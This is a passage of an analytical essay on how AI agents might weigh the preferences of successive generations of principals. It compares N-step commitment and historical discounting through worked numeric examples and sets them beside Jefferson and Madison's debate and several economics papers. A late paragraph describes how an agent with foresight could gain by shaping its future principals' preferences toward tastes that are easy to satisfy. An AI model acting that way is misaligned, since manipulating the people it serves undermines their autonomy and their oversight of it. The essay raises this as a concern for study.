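The scheme relies on discounting, which makes the distant future matter little to the generation in charge. Pitis observes that if the agent plays once and then works for 30 days, the first generation is better off than under perpetual work, whatever happens afterwards (0.5 + 2.70 × (1 − 0.9³⁰) = 3.09, compared with 3.00). Working for 25 days would be enough.

Someone designing the agent can choose N by deciding how much the first generation may lose. Its best plan is worth 3.20. Under N-step commitment, the agent also plays on days N, 2N, 3N and so on, counting from day 0, and each of those days replaces some work. The first generation therefore loses

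0.3 × (0.9ᴺ + 0.9²ᴺ + …) − 0.5 × (0.5ᴺ + 0.5²ᴺ + …)

The loss is 0.16 for N = 10, 0.04 for N = 20, 0.0107 for N = 32 and 0.0096 for N = 33. To keep the loss below 0.01, the designer needs a block of at least 33 days.

This calculation assumes that later planners also play only once per block. If they might play forever as soon as the first block ends, the loss is about 3 × 0.9ᴺ, and the first generation needs 55 days of control to keep the loss below 0.01.

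More patient people need much longer blocks. With a discount factor of γ, the share of a steady reward's value that lies more than N steps ahead is γᴺ. This share falls below 1% after 44 steps if γ is 0.9, after 152 if it is 0.97 and after 459 if it is 0.99. If each step is a year, a citizen with a factor of 0.97 would need control for 152 years to cover 99% of the value. With equally long blocks, the people who care most about the distant future therefore give up the largest share of value when their control ends.

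A short block can be enough when the agent's action is permanent. Under full commitment, the hotel's agent waits two years and expands in the third, when Alice's weight has grown to four times Bob's. If the agent resets the weights every two years, Alice's weight never exceeds twice Bob's, and the hotel never expands. With three-year blocks, the agent expands before the first reset and later planners cannot undo it, so the result is the same as under full commitment.

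### Who gains from a reset

How well the average generation does depends on what each day of play or work adds to all generations' valuations. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the generation living that day, 0.25 to the one before, 0.125 to the one before that, and so on, for a total of 1.00. A day of work is worth 3.00 in total. Each day of play therefore adds 2.00 less than a day of work, and the agent plays one day in N, so the average generation gets 3 − 2/N. This is 2.80 for N = 10 and 2.94 for N = 33.

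The generation that opens a block does better than average. With ten-day blocks, it gets 0.50 from play, and loses 0.46 from the total of 3.00 that it would get from perpetual work, because the agent does not work on days 0, 10, 20 and so on. Its total is 3.04. For someone whose next day of play is three days away, play adds only 0.06, while the missed work costs 0.34, which leaves 2.73. The values for the whole block are:

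| Day of the block | Value to that day's generation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 2.74 |
| 7 | 2.73 |
| 8 | 2.73 |
| 9 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 2.84 |

Only the opener does better than the 3.00 it would get from perpetual work, and only if N is at least 9. With eight-day blocks, the opener gets 2.98. Longer blocks raise the average, but with N = 33 the opener still gets more than the others, at 3.19 compared with between 2.83 and 2.99.

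The opener has no special claim to its advantage, since its place in the block depends only on when the agent started. The starting date also determines who is favoured under full commitment, but only one generation is favoured. N-step commitment favours a new generation every N days, at the expense of the others. Compared with full commitment, ten-day blocks raise each later opener's value by 0.04 and lower every other generation's, including the first's.

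So the argument for resets must depend on changing tastes. In Pitis's variant, the new taste for playing one day in ten is fully formed by day 10. An agent with ten-day blocks plays on days 0, 10, 20 and so on, as before, but generations with the new tastes value this course at between 3.12 and 3.31, with an average of 3.20. People with the original tastes would average 2.80 from the same behaviour.

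Ten-day blocks suit this example unusually well. With N = 33, the first generation keeps 3.19 of its 3.20, but the agent works until day 33 although people have wanted some play since day 10. The generation of day 10 gets 3.03 out of a possible 3.31. A longer block protects the first planner better but makes people wait longer for the agent to notice that they want something else.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

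Thomas Jefferson proposed a limit of this kind in a letter of 6 September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and enjoy its produce while they live. If a man could burden his land with debts beyond his lifetime, he argued, he could consume the produce of several generations to come, and the land would belong to the dead.

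To find how long a generation may bind itself, Jefferson first imagined people who are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for one. All their commitments would lapse on the same date, just as the weights do at the end of a block.

Real populations change daily, so they have no such date. Jefferson instead let each commitment run from the day people made it until a majority of the adults then alive had died. He estimated this period from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. A society with that many births a year, and the lifespans in the table, would contain 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would die within 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years.

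The mathematician Condorcet published almost the same argument that year. McLean (2009), in *Thomas Jefferson, James Madison, probability and constitutions*, thinks the two passages are so close that the men probably wrote them in collaboration. Condorcet argued that people who vote against a law have still agreed to accept the majority's decision, so the law has a kind of unanimous approval for as long as those who were citizens at the time remain a majority. He put the limit at about 20 years if people come of age at 21, and 18 if they come of age at 25.

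Jefferson applied his limit widely. He wanted France to declare in its new constitution that any debt still unpaid after 19 years would be void. Every law and constitution would expire after the same period, and enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right". The legislature could also end hereditary offices and titles, perpetual monopolies, and old grants of land to churches, hospitals and colleges. Compensating the holders would be generous but not required. He suggested that copyrights and patents should last 19 years instead of 14, partly to familiarise people with the number.

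One of Jefferson's examples resembles procrastination. Suppose Louis XV's generation had borrowed from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", with no interest for 19 years and 12⅝% a year for ever after. That later rate is roughly what lenders would need to earn 5% compound interest. The borrowers would have enjoyed the money and left their successors to pay for it. Jefferson thought the successors would owe nothing. Cancelling obligations works for debts, but it would not bring back the ore if the first generation had exhausted a mine. Resetting an agent's weights has the same limitation, because the new planner inherits whatever the old one has left.

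Jefferson also considered the objection that a law needs no expiry date if later generations are free to repeal it. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation often prevent a majority from getting its way, so a law that lapses by itself is easier to control than one that needs repealing. The same reasoning favours a scheduled reset over a right to override the agent, because later principals may be unable to agree on using that right.

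However, renewing a whole constitution on fixed dates would again give an arbitrary advantage to whoever opens a block. Someone who turned 21 on a renewal day could vote on the constitution at 21 and again at 40. Someone who turned 21 a day later would wait almost 19 years for a first vote and, if they died at 55 as in Jefferson's simplified society, would not live to vote again.

### Madison's objections

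James Madison objected in his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. He argued that they also benefit from improvements made by the dead and owe the dead something in return. A debt incurred to repel an invasion may benefit people for many generations, and 19 years might be too short to repay it. Madison thought obligations could fairly pass to successors as long as the living did not owe more than the dead had advanced.

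In the hotel example, the third year's owners lose by the expansion under full commitment, while every later generation gains far more. By Madison's test, the third year's owners could borrow to cover their loss and leave their successors to repay the loan. An agent that cancelled all obligations at each reset would rule out this arrangement, even though almost everyone would be better off under it. The agent could avoid this problem by resetting the weights and keeping existing contracts in force, but it would then need a way to distinguish a fair debt from one like the Genoese loan.

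Madison's second worry was about what happens near an expiry date. A government that needed periodic renewal might lapse, and the renewals would encourage factions. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire with them unless the legislature renewed them in time. As the date approached, property would lose value, steady work would seem less worthwhile, and shrewd people would profit at others' expense. An agent with a published reset date could cause similar trouble. Its principals would have little reason to begin a long project shortly before the next planner could cancel it, and whoever expected to be in charge on the reset day would have reason to delay decisions until then.

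Madison's own solution was tacit consent, the idea that if people do not object to an established law, we may infer that they accept it. He argued that even majority rule depends on tacit consent, because it binds the minority only because everyone has accepted it, and people born later have never done so expressly. Without tacit consent, each new citizen would have to agree to majority rule, or citizens would have to re-enact every law unanimously.

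One could build an agent on tacit consent by letting the inherited weights stand until the current principals object. But in the work-and-play example, every generation after the first would object, and the agent would again play for ever. Tacit consent therefore needs some obstacle to dissent, such as a vote or a waiting period, but Jefferson complained that such obstacles to repeal often defeat the majority. Madison rejected a general 19-year limit but still hoped that the United States would adopt Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb" on unjust burdens.

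### Staggered and random resets

Many of the difficulties with blocks arise because the whole plan lapses at once. *Fiscal Policy with Limited-Time Commitment* (Clymo and Lanteri, 2019) studies an alternative in which commitments overlap. With a delay of L periods, the government at time t inherits fixed policies for periods t through t + L − 1 and chooses the policy for period t + L.

A delay of one day is enough to stop procrastination in the work-and-play example. A day ahead, work is worth 0.27 and play 0.25, so every generation chooses work for its successor. If the first generation also chooses for its own day, it plays and gets 3.20, and all later ones get 3.00. These payoffs match those under full commitment, although no generation after the first controls more than one day. With ordinary blocks, the average generation gets only 2.94 even with 33 days of control.

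The delay has to be long enough for the patient objective to prevail. Valuing the hotel one year ahead only doubles the weight of Alice's stake relative to Bob's, compared with today. Bob's gain from another year of waiting is 2.5 times Alice's loss, so an agent without foresight still never expands. Valuing the hotel two years ahead quadruples the relative weight of Alice's stake, and the agent expands in the third year.

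Staggered decisions also adapt well to changing tastes. In Pitis's variant, a one-day delay leads the agent to play on days 0, 10, 20 and so on, and nobody has to choose a block length to suit the change. But no generation after the first can decide anything about its own day. Someone who believes that the living should govern themselves may find this harder to accept than an occasional reset.

Other economists have modelled governments that keep to a plan until a random date and then make a new one. Suppose the work-and-play agent has a one-in-ten chance of resetting each day. For any generation, later play adds 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05 on average, and later work adds 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.43. If the agent resets on a generation's own day, that generation adds another 0.50, for a total of 2.98. Otherwise it adds 0.30, for a total of 2.78.

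| Arrangement | Generation whose day is play | Other generations | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every 10 days | 3.04 | 2.73 to 2.84 | 2.80 |
| Random reset, one day in ten | 2.98 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| Staggered, one-day delay | 3.20 (first day only) | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Random resets give every generation the same chance of being favoured and reduce the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed generations from 0.31 to 0.20. They do not raise the average, because the agent plays equally often.

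### Taxes and carbon prices

In Clymo and Lanteri's model, governments are inconsistent over time because private investors look ahead. A government promises low taxes on capital to encourage investment, then wants to raise them once people have invested. Full commitment would remove this temptation, and they ask how much of its benefit a short commitment can provide.

In some models, a limited commitment gives exactly the same result as full commitment. One period is enough in an economy with no capital if the government borrows for one period at a time. If it issues bonds that mature after several periods, the commitment must last as long as the bonds. In an economy with capital, one period is enough if the government must balance its budget every period, and M periods are enough if it must balance its budget every M periods. But if the economy has capital and the government can borrow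 freely, no finite commitment exactly matches full commitment, because people's present decisions depend on taxes arbitrarily far ahead.

Clymo and Lanteri also fitted a model to the United States economy in which a tax on capital income pays for public spending. The government must balance its budget and can commit only to its future spending. One year of commitment closes about a third of the long-run welfare gap between no commitment and full commitment, and three years close about two thirds. Moving from no commitment to one year of commitment is worth a permanent increase in consumption of about 1.8%, including the effects of the transition.

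These figures can't be used to set N for an agent whose principals differ in patience, because all the households in the model share one constant discount factor and the conflict comes from the temptation to go back on promises to investors. The model's results on flexibility are more relevant to changing tastes. Clymo and Lanteri let the value of public spending vary unpredictably and compared plans that could adapt to the changes with plans that could not. The two kinds of plan gave similar results when the variations were as persistent as those in postwar American data, but the adaptable plans did much better when the variations were unrelated from one period to the next. This suggests that committing a short way ahead does little harm if what people want changes slowly.

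Climate policy may need much longer commitments. In *Carbon Taxes and Climate Commitment with Non-constant Time Preference*, Iverson and Karp (2021) model a game in which households decide how much to save and successive planners set climate policy. People's discount rates depend on how far ahead they are looking, so each planner would like to control its successors. Iverson and Karp find that the power to commit permanently would be very valuable, while a temporary power would have more modest value.

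Commitment may also not change what a planner does first. *Optimal Carbon Taxes with Non-Constant Time Preference* (Iverson, 2012) finds that, in a simpler climate model, the near-term carbon price is the same whether the first planner can bind its successors or must anticipate their choices. The work-and-play agent likewise plays on the first day whether it commits fully or decides afresh each day, so one cannot tell from an agent's first choice whether its plan will last.

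Falling discount rates also weaken the case that a generation loses little when its control ends. On Heal and Millner's schedule, the rate starts at 2% and keeps falling. A steady benefit of 1 a year is then worth about 55 over the first hundred years, another 55 over the next three hundred, and another 55 over the nine hundred after that. The total grows without limit, so the first block, however long, contains only a negligible share of the value that its first generation places on a permanent benefit.

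## Historical discounting: gradually reducing the weight of past preferences

With a 33-day block, the first generation's preferences determine everything the work-and-play agent does until day 33, and then they have no influence. Historical discounting, the other strategy that Pitis proposes, makes this change gradual. At every step, the agent keeps a share of its inherited weights and takes the rest from the current generation.

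The rule applies to each objective i separately:

new weight = η × old weight × (γᵢ ÷ γΣ) + (1 − η) × current generation's weight

The old weight is the objective's weight at the previous step. Multiplying it by the objective's own discount factor γᵢ and dividing by the common discount factor γΣ gives the weight that full commitment would use next. The agent's new weight is η times this inherited weight plus 1 − η times the current generation's own weight for the objective, where the retention factor η lies between 0 and 1. If η is 1, later generations have no influence and the rule reduces to full commitment. If η is 0, the agent decides afresh at every step.

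The choice of γΣ affects the plan under historical discounting, though not under full commitment. A smaller γΣ makes the inherited weights larger relative to the new ones the agent mixes them with, so the past counts for more. The calculations below use γΣ = 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

In the work-and-play example, work also has a discount factor of 0.9, so its inherited weight stays at 1. Every generation also gives work a weight of 1, so mixing the inherited and new weights changes nothing. Play has a discount factor of 0.5, so its inherited weight is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 each day. If η is 0.9, the new weight on play is 0.1 plus half the old weight. It falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and approaches 0.2. Under full commitment it would approach zero.

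This calculation also shows why the agent is slightly inconsistent at every step. On day 0, its plan for day 1 gives play a weight of 0.556, but when day 1 arrives, the weight is 0.6. A higher retention factor makes the gap smaller. With η = 0.95, the weight on day 1 is 0.578.

### Adding up the generations' valuations

Substituting the rule into itself shows what the weights consist of. Let wₛ be the weight that generation s itself gives to objective i. On day t, the agent's weight on that objective is

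(1 − η) × [wₜ + (ηγᵢ/γΣ)wₜ₋₁ + (ηγᵢ/γΣ)²wₜ₋₂ + …] + (ηγᵢ/γΣ)ᵗw₀

where the sum in square brackets goes back as far as generation 1.

A generation that lived k days ago already discounts today's rewards by γᵢᵏ, which accounts for the γᵢ in each term. The remaining factor, (1 − η)(η/γΣ)ᵏ, is the same for every objective. The agent therefore takes a weighted sum of the past and present generations' complete valuations, each measured from that generation's own date. The weight changes by a constant ratio, η/γΣ, with each day further back.

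With η = 0.9, the agent decides what to do on day 3 as follows.

| Generation | Agent's weight on it | Its value for play on day 3 | Its value for work on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0625 | 0.2187 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Weighted total | | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The agent works, although generation 3 would rather play. The planner with a single ranking of all generations overruled generation 3 for the same reason, but that planner also had to forecast what unborn generations would want. Historical discounting requires no forecast because it adds each generation's preferences only when that generation arrives.

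Generation 0 counts ten times as much as any other generation in this table, because the factor 1 − η does not apply to its weight. Its influence still declines, and on day 3 it supplies 73% of the total for work and 42% for play. Its share is smaller for play because it discounted play more steeply and so cared little about play on day 3. The first generation therefore loses influence sooner over objectives that it discounts more steeply.

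A designer could choose η by deciding how quickly the founders' influence should fade. Their share of the weight on work falls below half after 7 days if η is 0.9, after 14 days if it is 0.95 and after 35 days if it is 0.98.

In the table, all generations except the first have equal weights because η equals γΣ. If η is larger than γΣ, older generations count for more than recent ones, which is strange for a rule meant to reduce the influence of the past. With η = 0.98, for example, each generation after the founders counts for about 8% less than the one before it. Older generations' influence on today's choice still declines, because their own discounting outweighs the extra weight, but more slowly than a reader might expect.

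### If preferences stay the same

The agent plays on any day when 0.5 times the weight on play is more than 0.3 times the weight on work. The weight on work is always 1, so the agent plays whenever the weight on play is above 0.6.

The weight on play starts at 1 and falls towards

(1 − η) ÷ (1 − 0.556η)

which is the level where each new generation puts back exactly as much as the agent loses in a day. This level is 0.6 if η is 0.6. With a smaller η, the weight on play never gets down to 0.6 and the agent never starts to work. With η at exactly 0.6, the weights are 1, 0.73, 0.64, 0.61 and so on, always slightly too high, so the agent still plays for ever.

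How soon a more retentive agent starts to work depends on how fast the weight falls. On day 1 the weight is 1 − 0.444η, which is 0.6 or less if η is at least 0.9. An agent with η in that range plays once and then works. At η = 0.9, play and work tie on day 1, and the table shows the case where the agent works. It gives each generation's value for the resulting course, counted from that generation's own day. Pitis does not report these thresholds, but they follow from his rule.

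| Retention factor | Days of play | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.60 | No end | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.61 | 4 | 2.91 | 3.06 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| 0.63 | 3 | 3.06 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.90 to 1 | 1 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A little retention therefore does nothing to prevent procrastination. An agent that keeps half of its inherited weights acts the same as an agent with no memory, and every generation gets 1.00. When retention rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the value to the first generation jumps from 1.00 to 2.91.

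An impartial planner who weighted all generations equally would play for three days, as the agent does with η = 0.63. But a designer who aimed for 0.63 would risk a large loss for a small gain. If η rises from 0.63 to 0.90, generation 0 gains 0.14 and generations 1 and 2 lose only 0.18 and 0.20, but if η is set slightly below 0.63, every generation loses about two thirds of its value. In an example like this one, where a designer could easily misjudge the rewards, it is safer to set η too high than too low.

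When η is 0.9 or higher, the results are the same as under full commitment. Each new generation of the procrastinator wants a day of play, but a weight of at most 10% is too little for it to get one. Historical discounting does better in this case than N-step commitment, whose agent returns to play at every reset. In the long run, the average generation gets 3.00 under historical discounting and 2.80 under N-step commitment with ten-day blocks.

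The first generation still gets more than later generations, 3.20 against 3.00, entirely because of the starting weights. If the designer set the starting weight on play to its long-run value of 0.2 instead of 1, the agent would work from the first day and every generation would get 3.00. That would be more equal, but generation 0 would lose 0.20 and nobody would gain.

Historical discounting also limits the drift towards the most patient citizens. For the two citizens with annual discount factors of 0.97 and 0.96, the ratio of the more patient one's weight to the other's grows without limit under full commitment. Under historical discounting with γΣ = 0.97 and η = 0.98, the ratio levels off at 1.5, because each new generation restores part of the less patient citizen's weight.

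### If preferences change

Pitis illustrates the rule with his variant of the example, in which a taste for constant play gradually changes into a taste for play every tenth day. His results match a model in which the new taste is a third objective, with a discount factor of 0.9, that gives a reward of 0.5 for a day of play after at least nine days of work. The current generation's weight on constant play falls by 0.1 a day, from 1 on day 0 to 0 on day 10, and its weight on occasional play rises by the same amount. At each update, the agent uses the preferences of the day that has just ended, so it always learns of a change one day late.

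Pitis tries seven retention factors and reports how the first generation values each result. The last column of the table, which is not in his paper, shows the value to generation 10, the first generation to fully hold the new taste.

| η | Days of play at the start | Next day of play | Value to generation 0 | Value to generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Day 14 | 2.635 | 3.20 |
| 0.3 | 5 | Day 14 | 2.635 | 3.20 |
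| 0.5 | 3 | Day 12 | 2.932 | 3.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | Day 15 | 3.105 | 3.18 |
| 0.95 | 1 | Day 24 | 3.163 | 3.07 |
| 0.98 | 1 | Day 51 | 3.198 | 3.004 |
| 1 | 1 | Never | 3.200 | 3.000 |

After the next day of play, the agent plays every tenth day, except in the last row. With η = 0.5, for example, the weight on constant play falls from 1 to 0.78, 0.67 and then 0.59, so the agent plays on days 0, 1 and 2 and then works. It plays again on day 12, after nine days of work, because by then occasional play has enough weight.

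With η = 0.9, the weight on occasional play is only 0.35 on day 10 and does not pass 0.6 until day 15. With η = 0.98, it does not pass 0.6 until day 51. The people of day 10 would most like to play immediately, which would be worth 3.31 to them, and they get less of that value the more slowly the agent adapts.

Generation 0 never does worse with a higher retention factor η. Generation 10 does best with η = 0.5, but this is mostly luck. The agent with η = 0.5 finishes its early spell of play two days sooner than the agents with η = 0 and η = 0.3, so its next day of play also comes two days sooner. With any η below 1, the agent eventually plays every tenth day and later generations get 3.20 on average, though η affects how long the transition takes.

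Low retention factors look much better in this case than when preferences stay the same. An agent with η = 0.3, which never stops playing in the original example, stops after five days here because people naturally lose their taste for constant play. A designer who tested the rule only on changing tastes could easily choose a retention factor that would be disastrous for people whose tastes didn't change.

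N-step commitment can produce the same trade-off between generations 0 and 10. With 24-day blocks, the agent also plays once, works until day 24 and then plays every tenth day, so both generations get the same values as with η = 0.95. If tastes stay constant, the two strategies differ, because the agent with 24-day blocks would play again on days 24, 48 and so on.

If people want something unusual for a single day, a historical discounting agent with η = 0.95 gives that preference a weight of only 5%, and the effect then fades. An N-step commitment agent with 24-day blocks ignores the preference unless it resets on that day, in which case it adopts the preference for the whole block. Historical discounting is therefore less sensitive to the date on which people change their minds.

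### The claim about the long-run average

Pitis presents historical discounting as a way to optimise the long-run average of the generations' valuations (his equation 6) while giving early generations some of what they want. That claim is true only for particular combinations of η and γΣ. The calculations used to test it here are not in his paper.

In the long-run average, a reward's weight is the total it adds to the valuations of all the generations that care about it. Each unit of reward therefore has a weight of 1/(1 − γᵢ), which is 2 for play and 10 for work.

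Under historical discounting with constant preferences, the long-run weights are instead proportional to

1 ÷ (1 − ηγᵢ/γΣ)

The two formulas agree when η equals γΣ, which is also when every generation after the first has equal weight. The agent gives too much weight to patient objectives if η is larger than γΣ, and too much to impatient ones if it is smaller. The agent that keeps half of its inherited weights and plays forever makes the second error, since the long-run average favours work.

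As an example of the first error, suppose a day of play is worth 2 instead of 0.5. Every generation then values playing for ever at 2/0.5 = 4 and working for ever at 3, as before. Across the generations, a day of play adds 2 × 2 = 4 and a day of work adds 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the long-run average favours constant play.

An agent with η = 0.98 and γΣ = 0.9 does the opposite. The long-run weight on play is 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.98 × 0.556) = 0.044, and 2 × 0.044 = 0.088 is much less than the 0.3 from work. The agent plays for four days and then works for ever, which gives every later generation 3 instead of 4. These generations all have the same preferences, and none of them would choose perpetual work over perpetual play. With η = 0.9, the weight on play never falls below 0.2, so the agent plays every day and everyone gets 4. The agent makes the wrong choice for any η above about 0.93.

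This error is easy to make because a high retention factor looks safe in the two earlier tables. A designer who set η to 0.98 to prevent perpetual play in the original example would cause perpetual work in this one.

The problem disappears in the long run if γΣ is 1 and η is close to 1, since η/γΣ is then also close to 1. With play worth 2, γΣ = 1 and η = 0.98, the long-run weight on play is 0.23 times the weight on work, and 2 × 0.23 is more than 0.3. But the founders' influence lasts for some time. The agent plays for the first four days, works from day 4 to day 17, and then plays for good. With η = 0.999, it works until day 53. Moving η closer to 1 therefore brings the eventual weights closer to those of the long-run average, but more generations have to wait for them. The choice of γΣ also affects the original example, where an agent with γΣ = 1 ends up playing forever if η is below two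 thirds, so the common discount factor needs its own justification.

Correct weights are still not enough when an action has lasting effects. Consider the hotel again, with η and γΣ both at 0.9, and suppose that the chance to expand first arises after the agent has been running the hotel for decades. Alice's weight has by then settled at twice Bob's. An agent that plans from these weights compares the following values:

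| Choice | Alice's value, counted twice | Bob's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand now | 22.00 | 2.00 | 24.00 |
| Expand in a year | 20.67 | 3.67 | 24.33 |
| Never expand | 18.00 | 4.50 | 22.50 |

The agent plans to expand in a year. Next year the weights are the same, and the best plan is again to wait a year. It therefore never expands, and every generation gets 13.50. If it had expanded, the generation of that year would have got 13.00 and every later one 27.00. The agent forgoes this higher long-run average even though it weights Alice and Bob exactly as that average does.

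The agent fails because it adds up only the valuations of past and present generations. Future generations would gain most from a bigger hotel, but the agent doesn't count their valuations until they arrive. This omission does no harm in the work-and-play example, because today's choice doesn't affect what anyone can do tomorrow.

An agent built to foresee its own updates would instead treat the weights as settled in every future year, add up the weighted rewards, and discount the total at γΣ. Per unit of weight, expanding now would then be worth −1 + 6 × 0.9/0.1 = 53, and never expanding would be worth 3/0.1 = 30, so the agent would expand at once. The update rule fixes the agent's weights on each date, but its plans also depend on whether it expects those weights to change.

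The start date also matters. If the chance to expand exists from the first year, the founders' extra weight can lead even an agent without foresight to take it. With η = 0.9, Alice's weight relative to Bob's is 1, 1.77, 2.50 and 2.80 in the first four years, then declines to 2. The agent is indifferent at 2.5 and prefers to expand above it, so it expands in the third year if it breaks the tie that way, and otherwise in the fourth. It would make this investment for only a few years, and would turn it down a decade later. With η below about 0.87, the ratio never reaches 2.5 and the hotel never expands.

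### Memory in one person's choices

Ray, Vellodi and Wang (2017), in *Backward Discounting*, study an idea that sounds similar. They assume that people care about past pleasures as well as present and future ones, but care less about past pleasures the further back they lie. Someone aged 70 then cares more about what happened at 65 than at 30, and so wishes they had saved more at 30.

Discounting the past affects what people do in this model, even though past pleasures cannot be changed, because people also give some weight to how a future self will look back. A person of 30 might give weight α to her present self and the rest to herself at 70. When she compares this month with next month, her present self's impatience dominates, because the older self sees the two months as almost equally distant and gives both a small weight. When she compares two neighbouring months from the year she will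 be 50, her present self slightly prefers the earlier and her future self slightly prefers the later. If both selves count equally at that distance, the two preferences cancel and she is not impatient between those months.

This combination leads to a form of procrastination. The young person plans to save hard in middle age, but is less willing to do so once she gets there. Ray and colleagues also consider a person who foresees this. In their model, she does more of her extra saving early, because she cannot rely on her later selves to do it. In one numerical example, a 30-year-old who gives no weight to her retired self saves 34% of her income, and one who gives half the weight to that self saves 47%. Ray and colleagues use these figures to show how large the effect could be and do not claim that they are realistic.

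The work-and-play example shows how backward discounting could discourage procrastination. Suppose each day's decision-maker gives the person on day 10 twice as much weight as they give themselves, and that person multiplies the value of past play by 0.5 for each day that has passed and the value of past work by 0.9. On day 0, play is worth 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.501 and work is worth 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.509, so the decision-maker works. Work remains the better choice up to day 8. On day 9, play is worth 1.00 and work 0.84, because play is recent enough to be a pleasant memory on day 10. If nobody after day 10 looks ahead to a later self, everyone then plays for ever.

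In this example, the pressure to work comes from a later person who will look back, whereas under historical discounting it comes from earlier people who looked ahead. Ray and colleagues' decision-maker cares about how good the past was, while Pitis's agent ignores past rewards and keeps only what past people wanted for the future. Ray and colleagues mention giving weight to past selves as a variation, and report qualitatively similar results. In their later version, *Past and Future* (2024), the memory of past consumption is part of a person's present experience.

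Backward discounting can also affect an agent's incentives. Ray and colleagues describe someone who hires an agent to manage their business for some years and pay them an income, then writes the agent a letter of recommendation at the end. If the employer remembers recent income best, the agent has a reason to save the largest payments for last. An agent built to follow past preferences has no such reason, but an agent whose principals can replace it might.

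### Fading records of past rewards

Computer scientists have summarised an agent's past rewards with a sum that gives older rewards gradually less weight. In *Discounting the Past* (Dohmen and Trivedi, 2021), the value of a sequence of rewards at any date is the latest reward plus γ times the previous one, γ² times the one before, and so on. One of the paper's examples is a politician whose popularity depends mostly on recent events because voters forget.

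Dohmen and Trivedi prove that averaging this fading sum over all dates gives the ordinary average reward divided by 1 − γ. For example, if rewards of 3, 4 and 5 repeat forever and the memory factor γ is 0.5, the fading sum approaches a cycle of 7.43, 7.71 and 8.86, whose average is 8, twice the ordinary average of 4. Discounting the fading sum by λ per step instead of averaging it gives the ordinary discounted total divided by 1 − γλ.

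Neither change affects which strategy is best, because dividing every strategy's score by the same number preserves their order. The long-run weights under historical discounting come from the same kind of sum, but each objective has its own divisor, 1 − ηγᵢ/γΣ, because past generations discount each objective at a different rate. These unequal divisors change the order, which is why an agent with η = 0.98 comes to choose work over much better play.

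Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, come closest to Pitis's rule in a practical setting. They consider agents that share out resources repeatedly, such as passengers among taxis. To be fair over time, the agent must remember who has already received what. Their rule for updating each person's record is

new record = γₚ × old record + benefit received now

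where γₚ is between 0 and 1. With γₚ = 0, the agent considers only the present allocation, and with γₚ = 1, it remembers everything.

Kumar and Yeoh argue that complete memory can be unfair. In their example, Alice uses a service alone for ten steps before Bob joins. An agent that remembers everything may then give Bob most of the resources until he catches up, even though Alice took nothing from him. If Alice received 0.5 at each step, her complete record would total 5.0 when Bob arrives. With a discount factor of γₚ = 0.9, it would total about 3.3, and would fall to about 1.1 if she received nothing for the next ten steps.

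A fading record is also easier to learn from. If the largest possible benefit per step is 1 and γₚ is 0.9, a record never exceeds 10. Under complete memory it can reach 1,000 after a thousand steps, and the agent has to distinguish more and more situations as it grows. Kumar and Yeoh report that a reinforcement-learning agent learned fair policies with fading records but failed with complete ones as the horizon grew. The weights under historical discounting are similarly bounded if η is below 1 and γΣ is at least the highest individual discount factor, so such an agent might be able to learn with them too.

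That is only an analogy, because the two kinds of memory serve different purposes. Kumar and Yeoh's agent can compensate people who have done badly so far, but Pitis's agent cannot, because it keeps no record of how well anyone has done. In the hotel example, it would use the same weights whether or not the third year's owners had just paid for an expansion.

### Later work on the rule

Nobody appears to have used or tested historical discounting in published work since Pitis proposed it in 2023. Later papers have mostly focused on his impossibility theorem. Bahmani and colleagues cite it, but their agent maximises a total that is fixed at the start, so later generations have no influence on the weights. The evidence for historical discounting therefore consists of small worked examples in which the right answer is easy to calculate. No experiment has tested the rule with an agent that has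 to infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, also cite Pitis only on the need for rewards that depend on history. They propose judging an AI system by how well it has served different people at different times. They point out that such a system might influence what people want, and could have an incentive to do so because people with similar preferences may be easier to satisfy.

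This concern applies especially to historical discounting, because the agent takes part of its future weights from the people it serves. An agent that plans only from its present weights sees no benefit in changing those people's preferences. But the foresight that gets the hotel expanded also gives the agent a motive to shape its later principals. Because it foresees its own updates, it can raise its expected total by encouraging tastes that are easy to satisfy. A high retention factor would delay the benefit, but the new tastes would still dominate the weights in the end.

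## Whether earlier generations may bind later ones

Full commitment, N-step commitment and historical discounting all let people who are no longer an agent's principals influence what it does. Anyone who defends these strategies has to explain what is wrong with letting only the living decide. One answer is that an agent that drops its predecessors' plans is inconsistent, and another is that it wrongs the people who made them.

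### Is it a fault to change course?

Millner and Heal showed that a group whose members discount differently can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance. The members' own preferences don't settle which property to keep. Someone with a constant discount factor has both, so that person's choices cannot show which matters more. Millner and Heal conclude that the group has to choose on ethical grounds.

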